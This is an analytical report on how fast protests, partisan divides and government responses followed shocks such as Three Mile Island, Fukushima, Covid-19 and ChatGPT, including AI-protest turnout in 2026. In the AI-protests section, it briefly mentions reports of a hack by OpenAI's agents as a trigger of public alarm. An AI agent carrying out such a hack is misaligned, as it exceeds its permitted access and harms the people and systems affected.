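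The marches of 26 March, 15 days after the earthquake, are a better measure. About 250,000 people gathered in Berlin, Hamburg, Cologne and Munich. Here too, the German movement was already mobilized before the earthquake. In April 2010 it had gathered about 120,000 people for another human chain, and that autumn the government had angered the movement's supporters again by extending the working lives of the country's reactors.

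American campaigners also had a movement to build on, but it consisted mostly of separate fights against individual plants. In 1977 police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied the construction site at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and about 20,000 attended a legal rally there the next year. After Three Mile Island, Californians who were already fighting the Diablo Canyon plant helped fill the early rally in San Francisco. A national march in Washington took longer to organize because local groups first had to form a coalition.

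In Japan, where the Fukushima disaster happened, the largest marches came much later. A network based around second-hand shops, not an established anti-nuclear group, organized the April 2011 march in Tokyo. In spring 2012, as the government prepared to restart two reactors at the Ōi plant, people began to gather outside the prime minister's office every Friday. About 300 came at first. Three months later, on 29 June, organizers claimed at least 150,000 and police estimated fewer than 20,000. A regular time and place let hesitant people see how many others were coming before they decided whether to join, much as in Granovetter's model.

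These differences fit fairly well with how organized each country's movement was before the shock. Germany had the most active mass movement and responded fastest, while Japan's last big wave of anti-nuclear protest had been in the late 1980s. But Japanese opinion turned against nuclear power only in the months after the accident. The country was also recovering from a tsunami that had killed more than 15,000 people, and many felt that protest was inappropriate. German campaigners also had reason to hurry because Baden-Württemberg was holding a state election on 27 March. Three countries are too few to separate these explanations.

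By mid-2012, Japanese campaigners had had more than a year to organize, but the biggest crowds appeared only when the government moved to restart reactors. This suggests that campaigners may also need a government decision to protest against if they are to draw large crowds.

### Genetically modified crops

European campaigners began organizing against genetic engineering in the 1980s, about a decade before genetically modified crops reached the shops. Public opposition then surged in the late 1990s, even though there had been no accident involving the crops.

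Several events gave the campaigners an opportunity. In March 1996 the British government acknowledged a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human illness, after years of saying beef was safe. Ships carrying modified soybeans from the United States arrived that autumn, and Greenpeace protested at the ports. In August 1998 the researcher Árpád Pusztai said on British television that modified potatoes had harmed rats, a finding that other scientists disputed. By the following spring, large British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

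The campaigners already had arguments and contacts when people began to distrust food regulators after the beef scandal. The response came about three years after the beef announcement but well under a year after Pusztai's broadcast, so whether it was fast depends on which event counts as the trigger.

Crowd sizes are a poor measure of this campaign. One of its best-known British protests, in July 1999, involved only 28 Greenpeace activists, who began destroying a trial field of maize in Norfolk. A jury later acquitted them. A small group could win national attention because it chose a physical target and many people already shared its concern.

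This history can make years of organizing seem more reliable than it is, because researchers have less reason to study other groups that may have prepared just as long for a surge that never came.

### Protests about AI, 2023–2026

PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants, according to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. Around the spring of 2025, its largest protest had still attracted fewer than 50 people. These are the main published estimates for 2026:

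| Date | Day | Place | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Saturday | London | 300–500 |
| 11 July | Saturday | San Francisco | hundreds |
| 17 September | Thursday | San Francisco | about two dozen |
| 20 October | Tuesday | San Francisco, one of 50 cities and campuses | about two dozen |
| 19 November | Thursday | San Francisco | more than 100 |
| 21 November | Saturday | London | about 1,000 |
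| 5 December | Saturday | London | hundreds |

The February march shows how uncertain such numbers are. PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at more than 300, while Pull The Plug, which helped organize it, estimated 500. A participant writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". Miller explains that PauseAI's figures count the most people present at one time, not everyone who joined, and that nobody could see the whole crowd at once. Since organizers usually benefit from a high count, their estimates of 300 to 500 are more believable than "thousands".

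Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September, according to Foot, after reports of the hack by OpenAI's agents and researchers' warnings about extinction. Campaigners soon gathered outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's office. Foot dates the gathering to Tuesday 15 September, but IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) puts it on Wednesday. Neither estimates how many people came.

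Only about two dozen people attended a rally in San Francisco on 17 September, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) had announced the rally two days earlier, soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. In July, before the September alarm, hundreds had marched between the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Photos* (Hunter, 2026).

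The timing of the September rally may explain much of that drop. It was on a Thursday morning, the last day of a software conference, whereas the July march was on a Saturday. The four largest protests in the table were all on Saturdays. The September turnout therefore does not show that people had become less willing to protest.

Critics saw the September protests as artificial. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) called the marchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic "small but vocal". The crowds were small, but preparation does not make a protest insincere. The human chain to Stuttgart, for example, took far more planning than printing T-shirts does.

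The "Freeze AI Now" walkout on 20 October was more ambitious. Its organizer, Irreplaceable, had launched only in August, but its founders included climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organizations, including the Women's March and National Nurses United. These networks helped the new group hold rallies in 50 American cities and campuses.

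The walkout came about 38 days after Amodei's call, so organizing it across the country took about as long as organizing the Washington march after Three Mile Island. The known turnout was tiny, with about two dozen people at OpenAI's San Francisco office. If every site had attracted 24, the national total would have been 1,200. Some campus rallies may have been much larger, and holding the walkout on a Tuesday may have reduced turnout because people had to leave work or class.

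Crowds were larger in November. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) reports that more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters as its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Two days later, PauseAI held its largest rally so far in London. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, and Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* put the turnout at about 1,000, though both figures may come from the organizers. Mills reports that hundreds joined a march held by Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion on 5 December.

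It is unclear whether the September news made the November rally any bigger. Before it, Miller had estimated that the group's protests were doubling in size about every seven months, while warning against taking the exact rate seriously. Starting from 300 people in February, that rate predicts

300 × 2^(8.7/7) ≈ 710

people 8.7 months later. Starting from Pull The Plug's estimate of 500 gives about 1,180. The actual turnout falls between the two, so earlier growth could account for all of it. But if only about 150 of the February marchers came for PauseAI, the prediction is about 355, and the November rally looks like a real surge.

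The November crowd was two to three times the size of February's. The big German marches of March 2011 were about twice the size of the previous year's human chain, and the Washington march was three to six times the size of the Seabrook rally. The AI protests grew by a similar factor over a slightly shorter period, but from a very small base. In the first half of 2026, PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would attend events fairly reliably.

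Turnout was also low compared with online support. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 sign-ups, the 1,000 people at the November rally equal at most 5% of that number. Miller's most hopeful scenario is a march of a million people after an AI catastrophe. Growing from 1,000 to a million takes about ten doublings, or nearly six years at one doubling every seven months. A shock would have to increase turnout by a far larger factor than either nuclear accident did to bring out a million people within weeks.

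### Why opposition to data centres grew differently

Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, spread through many local disputes rather than a few central marches. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly matching the total for all of 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* that the number of opposition groups had more than doubled to 833, across 49 states.

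Data Center Watch described this as a lasting change. However, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter. The number of projects was down 40%, though still more than twice the quarterly average for 2025. The numbers also depend on how much companies propose to build. A "group" could be a large campaign or a few neighbours, so the count of 833 groups does not show how many people took part.

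Local opponents of data centres have several advantages over people who want to stop AI development as a whole. A data centre usually needs permission from local officials, who meet on known dates and may have the power to refuse, so opponents know whom to pressure and by when. For example, a photograph in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* (Shah, 2026) shows protesters outside Winchester Hall, the seat of county government in Frederick, Maryland, on 18 July 2026. Two dozen voters can also put much more pressure on a county council than they could on OpenAI by protesting outside its office.

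Each new proposal can also act as a trigger event for the people who live nearby. They don't have to wait for alarming national news, and they can copy methods that worked elsewhere. Neighbours may also have lower thresholds for joining, because they know one another and the building would affect them all.

Local campaigns could also draw on experienced organizers. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes climate activists starting to oppose data centres as progress on climate policy stalled. The campaigns grew in both Democratic and Republican areas (Engelfried, 2026, *The data center backlash that's uniting America*), so organizers could recruit neighbours from either party.

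By late 2026, protests against AI and protests against data centres had begun to overlap. Some protesters outside OpenAI's office in October carried signs opposing data centres, and the December marchers in London wanted limits on both AI and data centres. After a future AI incident, organizers could try to reach thousands of people through existing local groups. Many of those people might not come, however, because someone who wants a data centre built elsewhere does not necessarily want AI development to stop.

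## How quickly a new technology becomes a partisan issue

Partisan sorting, in which supporters of different parties come to hold different views on an issue, took weeks with Covid-19 but has taken years with AI. Labow reports that in September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. Less than five years earlier, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats.

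### How supporters learn their side's view

A politician who takes a visible position on a new technology gives supporters an elite cue, a signal of which view belongs to their side. People who follow politics closely notice the cue first, and others learn of it later from the news or from friends. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons people follow such cues. A trusted party's position saves them the work of studying the issue, and agreeing with it confirms that they belong. Cues influence opinion most on new and difficult issues that people know only through the news.

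The best-known account is John Zaller's, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message changes someone's opinion only if that person both receives it and accepts it:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept once received).

People who follow politics closely hear more political messages, but they are also better at recognizing and rejecting those that conflict with their side's values. Suppose Democratic leaders warn about a technology and Republican leaders praise it. An attentive Democrat might have an 80% chance of hearing each message, and if they hear it, a 70% chance of accepting the warning and a 10% chance of accepting the praise. They then have a 56% chance of being persuaded by the warning and an 8% chance of being persuaded by the praise. An inattentive Democrat might have a 20% chance of hearing each message, a 70% chance of accepting the warning and a 50% chance of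 accepting the praise. Their chances of being persuaded are 14% for the warning and 10% for the praise, so they hardly lean either way. The gap between the parties therefore opens first among attentive people. If leaders of both parties give the same warning, attentive people on both sides move together.

Zaller's model doesn't specify how long partisan sorting takes, but repetition can speed it up. If an inattentive person has a 20% chance of hearing their party's message in any one week, they have an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of hearing it at least once in eight weeks. Sorting could therefore spread well beyond political enthusiasts during an eight-week takeoff, provided party leaders disagreed loudly from the start.

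Edward Carmines and James Stimson described a much slower process in *Issue Evolution* (1989), using race in American politics as their example. The parties in Congress did not differ clearly on racial equality in the 1950s. The 1958 elections brought more liberal Democrats into the Senate, and in 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act, for president. Voters could then see a difference between the parties, and the views of ordinary Democrats and Republicans moved apart over the following years. Part of the change came from new politicians and new voters replacing old ones, which takes decades.

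The two accounts are compatible because much of the delay in race becoming a partisan issue came before the parties had clearly taken different positions, while Zaller mainly addressed what happens once party leaders send different messages.

### Covid-19 in the United States

The United States reported its first case of Covid-19 on 20 January 2020 (Pickup, Stecula and van der Linden, *Novel Coronavirus, Old Partisanship*, 2020). President Trump, prominent Republicans and conservative media at first dismissed the danger.

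Democrats and Republicans in Congress also soon began sending different messages about the virus. In *Elusive Consensus* (2020), Green, Edgerton and colleagues tested how well a computer model could predict a member's party from the text of a tweet about it. Democrats wrote more about public health and workers, and Republicans more about China and business. The difference peaked in mid-February, about four weeks after the first case.

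Other studies of politicians' messages confirm that the parties differed, but they cover too long a period to show when they split. *Partisan Differences in Twitter Language Among US Legislators During the COVID-19 Pandemic* analyzed more than 300,000 tweets from January to October 2020. Democrats put more emphasis on testing and racial disparities in care, and Republicans on vaccine development and hospital equipment. Box-Steffensmeier and Moses (2021), in *Meaningful messaging*, found that the parties' messages also differed in tone, and that tone affected how far a message spread.

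Americans had divided along party lines over COVID-19 by 20–23 March 2020, about nine weeks after the first US case and one week after Trump declared a national emergency. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans on those days (*Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, 2021). After adjustment for age, income, education, state and other characteristics, Democrats were 17 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say they were avoiding contact with other people, 12 points more likely to say they were avoiding gatherings and 9 points more likely to say they were washing their hands more often. Adjusting for local deaths, local rules and news habits did not consistently remove the gaps.

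These gaps were small compared with how much both parties changed their behavior. In the same survey, 77% of all respondents were avoiding gatherings. Some Democrats may also have exaggerated their caution, and some Republicans their lack of it, to show which side they were on. Phone data make it unlikely that exaggeration explains the gaps entirely. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined phone locations with 13,334 survey responses and found that the partisan gap lasted from April 2020 to February 2021, even among people at high risk of dying from the virus.

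The direction of the gap probably depended more on who was president than on any lasting difference in how much Democrats and Republicans fear disease. Gadarian and colleagues note that Republicans were more concerned about Ebola than Democrats were during the Obama administration.

Supporters do not always follow their party's politicians, however. *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* examined 14,519 tweets from February to December 2020, in which Republican legislators tended to celebrate the rapid development of a Covid-19 vaccine. Yet Republican voters were less likely than Democrats to get vaccinated in 2021. By then a Democrat was president and some conservative commentators were attacking the vaccines, so voters had more than one cue to follow.

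### Canada, where the parties stayed together

Canada reported its first Covid-19 case on 15 January 2020, five days before the United States, but its politicians did not divide along party lines. Merkley and colleagues collected tweets by members of parliament up to 28 March and read all 1,260 that mentioned the virus. In those tweets, no member called the danger exaggerated, and members of all three main parties encouraged social distancing to about the same extent.

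Canadian voters did not divide along party lines over COVID-19. Merkley and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people on 2–6 April 2020, about 11 weeks after the first case. Supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or in how much they practised social distancing. Across 87 municipalities, places that had voted more heavily for the Conservatives searched for "coronavirus" about as often as other places did.

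The comparison with the United States is slightly unfair, because the Canadian analysis adjusted for left–right ideology and the American one did not. Conservatives tend to be further right, so adjusting for ideology can hide part of the difference between parties. Ideology did matter in Canada, where consistently left-wing people rated the threat at 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 and consistently right-wing people rated it at 0.71. But Merkley and colleagues describe the party differences as very small even before the adjustment.

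The Canadian consensus later weakened. *Regional and temporal patterns of partisan polarization during the COVID-19 pandemic* found more polarization in conservative provinces such as Alberta during strict lockdowns, though polarization was linked much less strongly to conservative politics than in the United States.

A comparison of two countries cannot prove that politicians caused the difference. Canadian Conservatives may have stayed in the consensus because their voters were already worried. But the U.S. Congress split weeks before most Americans were worried about the virus, which makes it more likely that politicians led public opinion. If they did, a new danger does not automatically become partisan, even in its first 11 weeks.

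### How the parties changed places on AI

The longest record of party views on AI comes from Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives most of the figures up to 2025, and Roser gives those for 2026. The figures for each party include independents who lean towards it.

| Pew poll | Democrats more concerned than excited | Republicans more concerned than excited | Gap |
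|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | about 45% | Republicans higher by about 15 points |
| August 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans higher by 13 |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Democrats higher by 1 |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats higher by 7 |

Tech Brew puts the Republican lead at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, but Anderson and Bishop's figures imply 13 points in 2023.

Concern about AI rose by roughly 15 points among both Democrats and Republicans between 2021 and 2023. The release of ChatGPT therefore seems to have alarmed both parties about equally, as Zaller's model would predict when party leaders have not taken opposing sides.

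The parties separated later. Between August 2023 and June 2025, Republican concern fell by 9 points while Democratic concern rose by 5. At that pace, the gap between them would change by only about 1 point in eight weeks. The further change in the gap in the year to June 2026 came almost entirely from Democrats. A 7-point gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 3,488, but the 6-point change in the gap since 2025 is only slightly more than chance could produce, because it combines the sampling errors of four groups.

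Republican concern may have fallen because Trump returned to office in January 2025 and promoted AI. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The timing fits, but the 2023 and 2025 readings are nearly two years apart, so Republican concern may have begun to fall before the election. Trump's return also cannot explain the 15-point rise in Democratic concern before August 2023.

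Views of the government changed more sharply. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%.

This reversal may have come soon after the change of president. In late March 2025, about nine weeks after Trump's inauguration, Anderson and Bishop found that 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans distrusted the United States to regulate AI. Democrats trusted the European Union more than their own country to do so. Anderson and Bishop worded their question differently, so the two sets of figures do not form one trend. Both sets probably reflect feelings about the administration as much as about AI.

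Partisan feeling has also reached individual companies. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap was 1 point in 2026, although the company had angered the Trump administration earlier that year by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to The Harris Poll (2026), each company's score is based on about 325 ratings, so the score among each party's supporters may be based on only 100 to 150. OpenAI's 12-point gap is probably real, but Anthropic's true gap could easily be several points in favor of either party.

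In the same Axios Harris poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. More Democrats (40%) than Republicans (32%) feared for their own careers and wages.

### Party differences in autumn 2026

The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question. Two September polls found gaps of more than 20 points, but a survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), published in July, found almost none:

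| Question | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | July | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| AI's risks are "very serious" (Economist/YouGov) | 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The gap may not have grown over the summer, because the July question counts even slight worry, so its results may not show a large difference in how strongly people feel. YouGov and Labow give no earlier party figures for the September questions, so it is unclear whether that month's alarm changed the gap.

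In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans still wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, protection for workers and innovation. They differed more on competition with other countries and on limiting environmental harm. Earlier that month, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) had presented concern about AI's environmental impact as a rare point of unity. Both could be true, since people may share a concern but disagree about whether the government should act on it.

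Voters had not settled on which party to trust with AI. Three September polls gave three different pictures:

- In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put the Democrats ahead by 42% to 29% among registered voters.
- Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a New York Times/Siena poll with a small Republican lead.

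Part of the disagreement comes from the answer choices. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when a voter volunteered it, and 13% did, so some people who trusted neither party probably picked one anyway. Another 16% gave no opinion on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the six other issues in the poll. Many voters had apparently not yet learned what either party stood for on AI, so a clear cue from a leader could still influence them.

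### What makes an AI bill partisan

Lawmakers had divided over some AI bills before ChatGPT existed. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied debates over AI laws in three states. They identify four possible triggers of polarization: how lawmakers define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

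How a problem is defined can affect whether it becomes a partisan issue. In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could bring racial bias into these decisions, and opponents disputed that this bias existed. The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasized transparency, and lawmakers dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

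Illinois lawmakers disagreed over how to regulate AI in hiring. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. In the survey, 67% of Democratic legislators preferred formal regulation of AI, compared with 38% of Republicans.

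In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, while a 2022 bill limiting facial recognition won some Republican votes. Insurers testified against the first bill, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and no academics testified. Six academics supported the second bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. The bills also differed in subject and in the businesses they affected, so the academics' support may not explain the Republican votes.

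When AI becomes part of an existing partisan dispute, opinion about it can divide along the same party lines. Among the legislators surveyed, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. For online recommendations, which had no history of partisan dispute, the figures were 53% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans.

These percentages are rough because only about 2% of the legislators Jacobson and colleagues contacted took part, and the sample included around 43 Democrats, giving that group a margin of error of about 15 points. The case studies also cover only bills that passed, so they leave out any that failed because of partisanship. Still, the case studies show that time alone did not determine how partisan AI became. Leaders would also have to define a sudden AI incident, and their first definition could decide whether both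 parties responded.

### Divisions that politicians could use

A sharper split could form around beliefs about AI's economic effects. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in which Borwein and colleagues asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs. They identified four groups using latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers.

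Borwein and colleagues found that one group expected AI to help workers and consumers, while another expected companies to use it to replace workers and harm consumers. People who felt threatened preferred policies that would delay or prevent job losses, while optimists favoured retraining and other help for workers to adapt. These beliefs already lined up with political preferences, and Borwein and colleagues warn that politicians could exploit the divisions.

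The survey suggests that politicians could build on a disagreement that already exists. A leader who blamed AI for a wave of layoffs would already have a receptive audience, so partisan sorting could go faster than it did between 2023 and 2026. But a single survey cannot show how fast sorting would happen, or whether people took their beliefs from their party or chose a party that suited their beliefs.

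### Faster mobilization, harder legislation

Partisanship can help people mobilize because a party already has mailing lists, donors, volunteers and friendly media. Suppose 2% of 1,000 Democrats and 2% of 1,000 Republicans would join a protest about AI, or 40 people in all. If Democratic leaders take up the cause, the Democratic share might triple to 6% while the Republican share halves to 1%. The crowd would grow to 70, but the number of Republicans in it would fall from 20 to 10.

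Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the target. A company facing a boycott might care only about the total. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so they usually need support from both parties, and Republican senators would have less reason to listen. A party that controls the government, as Democrats did in Colorado in 2021, can pass a law without any votes from the other side.

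There is less evidence that partisanship speeds up mobilization than there is for the partisan gap itself. Democrats took more precautions than Republicans in March 2020, but the surveys cannot show whether partisanship made Democrats more careful or only made Republicans less careful. If it only made Republicans less careful, it reduced the total response.

An early split can also be hard to undo. According to Pickup and colleagues, Trump and other Republicans had withdrawn many of their first claims about Covid-19 by May 2020, yet the partisan gap in behaviour lasted until at least the following February. In September 2026, slight majorities of Republicans and large majorities of Democrats still thought AI development was too fast, so lawmakers who wanted to slow it could find support among both parties' voters.

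## How long governments take to respond

Three days after the Fukushima accident began, the German government suspended its plan to keep the country's nuclear reactors running longer. Parliament passed the law to close them all on 30 June 2011, more than three months after the accident. A government's response time therefore depends heavily on whether one counts its first order, which a minister or regulator can often issue alone, or a lasting law, which needs a vote.

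Public pressure can speed up only part of a government's response. Officials still have to find out what went wrong, check what existing law lets them do, draft legislation and consult the companies it would affect. Lawmakers then have to find time to consider it.

### Why policy stays still and then changes abruptly

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, explains why some proposals get through this process quickly. Drawing on 247 interviews in and around the federal government in Washington, Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently. Specialists may spend years refining a proposal that no politician wants. Then a disaster or an election opens a "policy window", a short period in which supporters can present their proposal as the answer to a problem that officials now want to solve.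 The window closes when attention moves on or officials feel they have done enough, so anyone who starts drafting a proposal after the disaster will probably be too late.

Kingdon's idea of a policy window is easier to apply to the past than to the future, because researchers tend to identify a window by the policy that governments adopted during it.

Baumgartner and Jones found that over decades of US federal spending, most budgets changed only modestly from one year to the next, but huge rises and cuts were far more common than a bell curve would predict. They attribute this pattern to friction. Leaders can deal with only a few issues at a time, and vetoes and voting rules block small adjustments, so pressure builds until it forces a large change.

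The same accident could reverse policy in one country and leave it unchanged in a neighboring one, depending on how much pressure campaigners had already built up. Suppose a country changes its policy only when pressure reaches 12 units, and an accident adds 8. If years of campaigning have already built up 5 units, the total reaches 13 and policy changes at once, but if they have built up only 3, the total is 11 and policy stays the same. Nobody can measure pressure in this way, but Bauer and colleagues cite a comparison of European countries after Fukushima that is consistent with this idea. It found that policy changed only where several conditions together made the situation "ripe for change".

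### First orders and lasting laws

The table gives the lag from each shock to a first national order and to the main law or permanent rule that followed:

| Shock | First order | Lag | Main law or rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Regulator's bulletin to nuclear plants, 1 April | 4 days | Emergency planning rule, August 1980 | 17 months |
| Fukushima, 11 March 2011 (Germany) | Suspension of longer reactor lives, 14 March | 3 days | Parliament's vote for the phase-out law, 30 June | 111 days |
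| Covid-19, first US case, 20 January 2020 | Public health emergency, 31 January | 11 days | $2.2 trillion relief law, 27 March | 67 days |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 (Italy) | Restriction of ChatGPT, 30 March 2023 | 120 days | EU AI Act in force, 1 August 2024 | 20 months |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 (United States) | Executive order on AI, 30 October 2023 | 334 days | No comparable law by autumn 2026 | |

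Officials issued all these first orders under powers they already had. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, could write to the plants it supervised without outside approval. NRC's *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979) described the accident and asked operators, especially those with reactors from the same manufacturer, to take certain actions. The NRC also stopped granting operating licences.

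On 2 July 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to stay shut indefinitely, according to *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by the local campaign group TMIA. Pennsylvania's governor had written ten days earlier to oppose a restart. The letter may have influenced the order, but the NRC could also have decided on safety grounds alone.

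A permanent rule took much longer. Evacuation planning around the plant had been so poor that Congress pressed the NRC to improve it, according to an NRC history. The new rule required every nuclear utility to have a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of its plant. The NRC held workshops on the proposal, and its *Task IIIA2 Emergency Preparedness and Radiation Effects* dates the staff paper on the final version to 3 June 1980, more than 14 months after the accident.

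Italy's restriction of ChatGPT also came from a regulator. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI, under the EU's privacy law, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order cited a lack of age checks and of legal grounds for collecting the data, and did not mention public pressure. It came 120 days after ChatGPT's release, but that figure overstates how long the authority needed once it had a specific breach to act on.

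Governments can be slow to respond even when they already have the legal power to act. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make AI developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Biden could have invoked that law much sooner, so a lack of legal power cannot explain why the order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release. His officials spent part of that time negotiating voluntary promises, which seven companies made in July. Biden signed the order two days before the summit at Bletchley, which may have served as a deadline.

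A government can save months if it has already drafted the legislation it needs. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. Officials had already prepared a bill for an influenza pandemic, which gave them much of the text.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, but negotiations continued for more than a year after ChatGPT came out. Lawmakers disagreed about the original text, and because of ChatGPT they also had to decide how to regulate models that can do many different tasks.

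The Senate passed the CARES Act, the American relief law of March 2020, by 96 votes to 0, and President Trump signed it two weeks after declaring a national emergency. Democrats and Republicans in Congress had been describing the virus differently since February, but lawmakers who disagree about a danger can still agree on spending, and this law sent money to voters and businesses in every state. Restricting an industry is harder because it creates obvious losers who can lobby against it.

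### Germany in 2011

Germany is a good case for separating public opinion from other causes, because a state election and an earlier phase-out plan could each also explain its decision on nuclear power. Danger at home explains little of that decision. Schneider (2025), in *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games*, notes that Germany had a low risk of nuclear accidents and natural disasters compared with other rich countries, yet had the most extreme reaction.

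Chancellor Angela Merkel announced the suspension on 14 March, according to the German broadcaster DW. World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state* dates her three-month moratorium and the immediate closure of the oldest plants to 15 March. The four big marches took place on 26 March, too late to have caused either announcement, but the human chain of 12 March could have contributed. According to Schneider, Merkel mentions both the chain and the coming state elections in her memoir, and describes a climate in which "we can't just carry on as before".

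Baden-Württemberg, a state with four reactors, voted on 27 March. Its premier, Stefan Mappus, was an ally of Merkel and a strong supporter of nuclear power. PRI's *German chancellor Angela Merkel suffers blow* (2011) reports that Economy Minister Rainer Brüderle privately told business leaders the moratorium was a political ploy, and that the minutes were leaked to a newspaper. Merkel said after the election that events in Japan had changed her view. Neither statement establishes the government's motive, because Brüderle was speaking to an audience that disliked the closures and Merkel had good reason to deny an electoral motive.

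Researchers also disagree about how much the election mattered. According to Schneider, Haunss and colleagues considered it secondary to the government's national strategy. They argued that supporters of a phase-out won the public debate by quickly putting forward a coherent set of demands. Other researchers credit a real change of belief among leading politicians. Schneider finds competition for votes more plausible, partly because Markus Söder, the Bavarian minister who was among the first to call for a moratorium, later changed his positions several times before elections. A study based on interviews with senior insiders also concluded that the government wanted to take away the Green Party's best campaign issue.

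What happened after the election suggests that the moratorium was more than a campaign tactic for Baden-Württemberg. Merkel's party lost control of the state after 58 years, and the Greens doubled their share of the vote, though a dispute over a railway station in Stuttgart also hurt the government, so the result didn't reflect only opinion on nuclear power. Merkel could then have let the moratorium lapse after three months, but parliament made the closures permanent and set 2022 as the final date for nuclear power. The government was still under electoral pressure, however, because three more German states were due to vote by September and the Greens were now much stronger.

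The earlier phase-out plan helps explain why the law passed so quickly. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a gradual exit around 2000, and Merkel's government reversed it only in late 2010. The University of Texas at Austin (2014) argues that the 2011 decision only sped up a phase-out that parliament had authorized before and voters strongly supported. That understates the change, since the new plan closed eight reactors at once. Still, the parties and companies had already negotiated over much of the plan, and most opposition politicians already wanted a phase-out.

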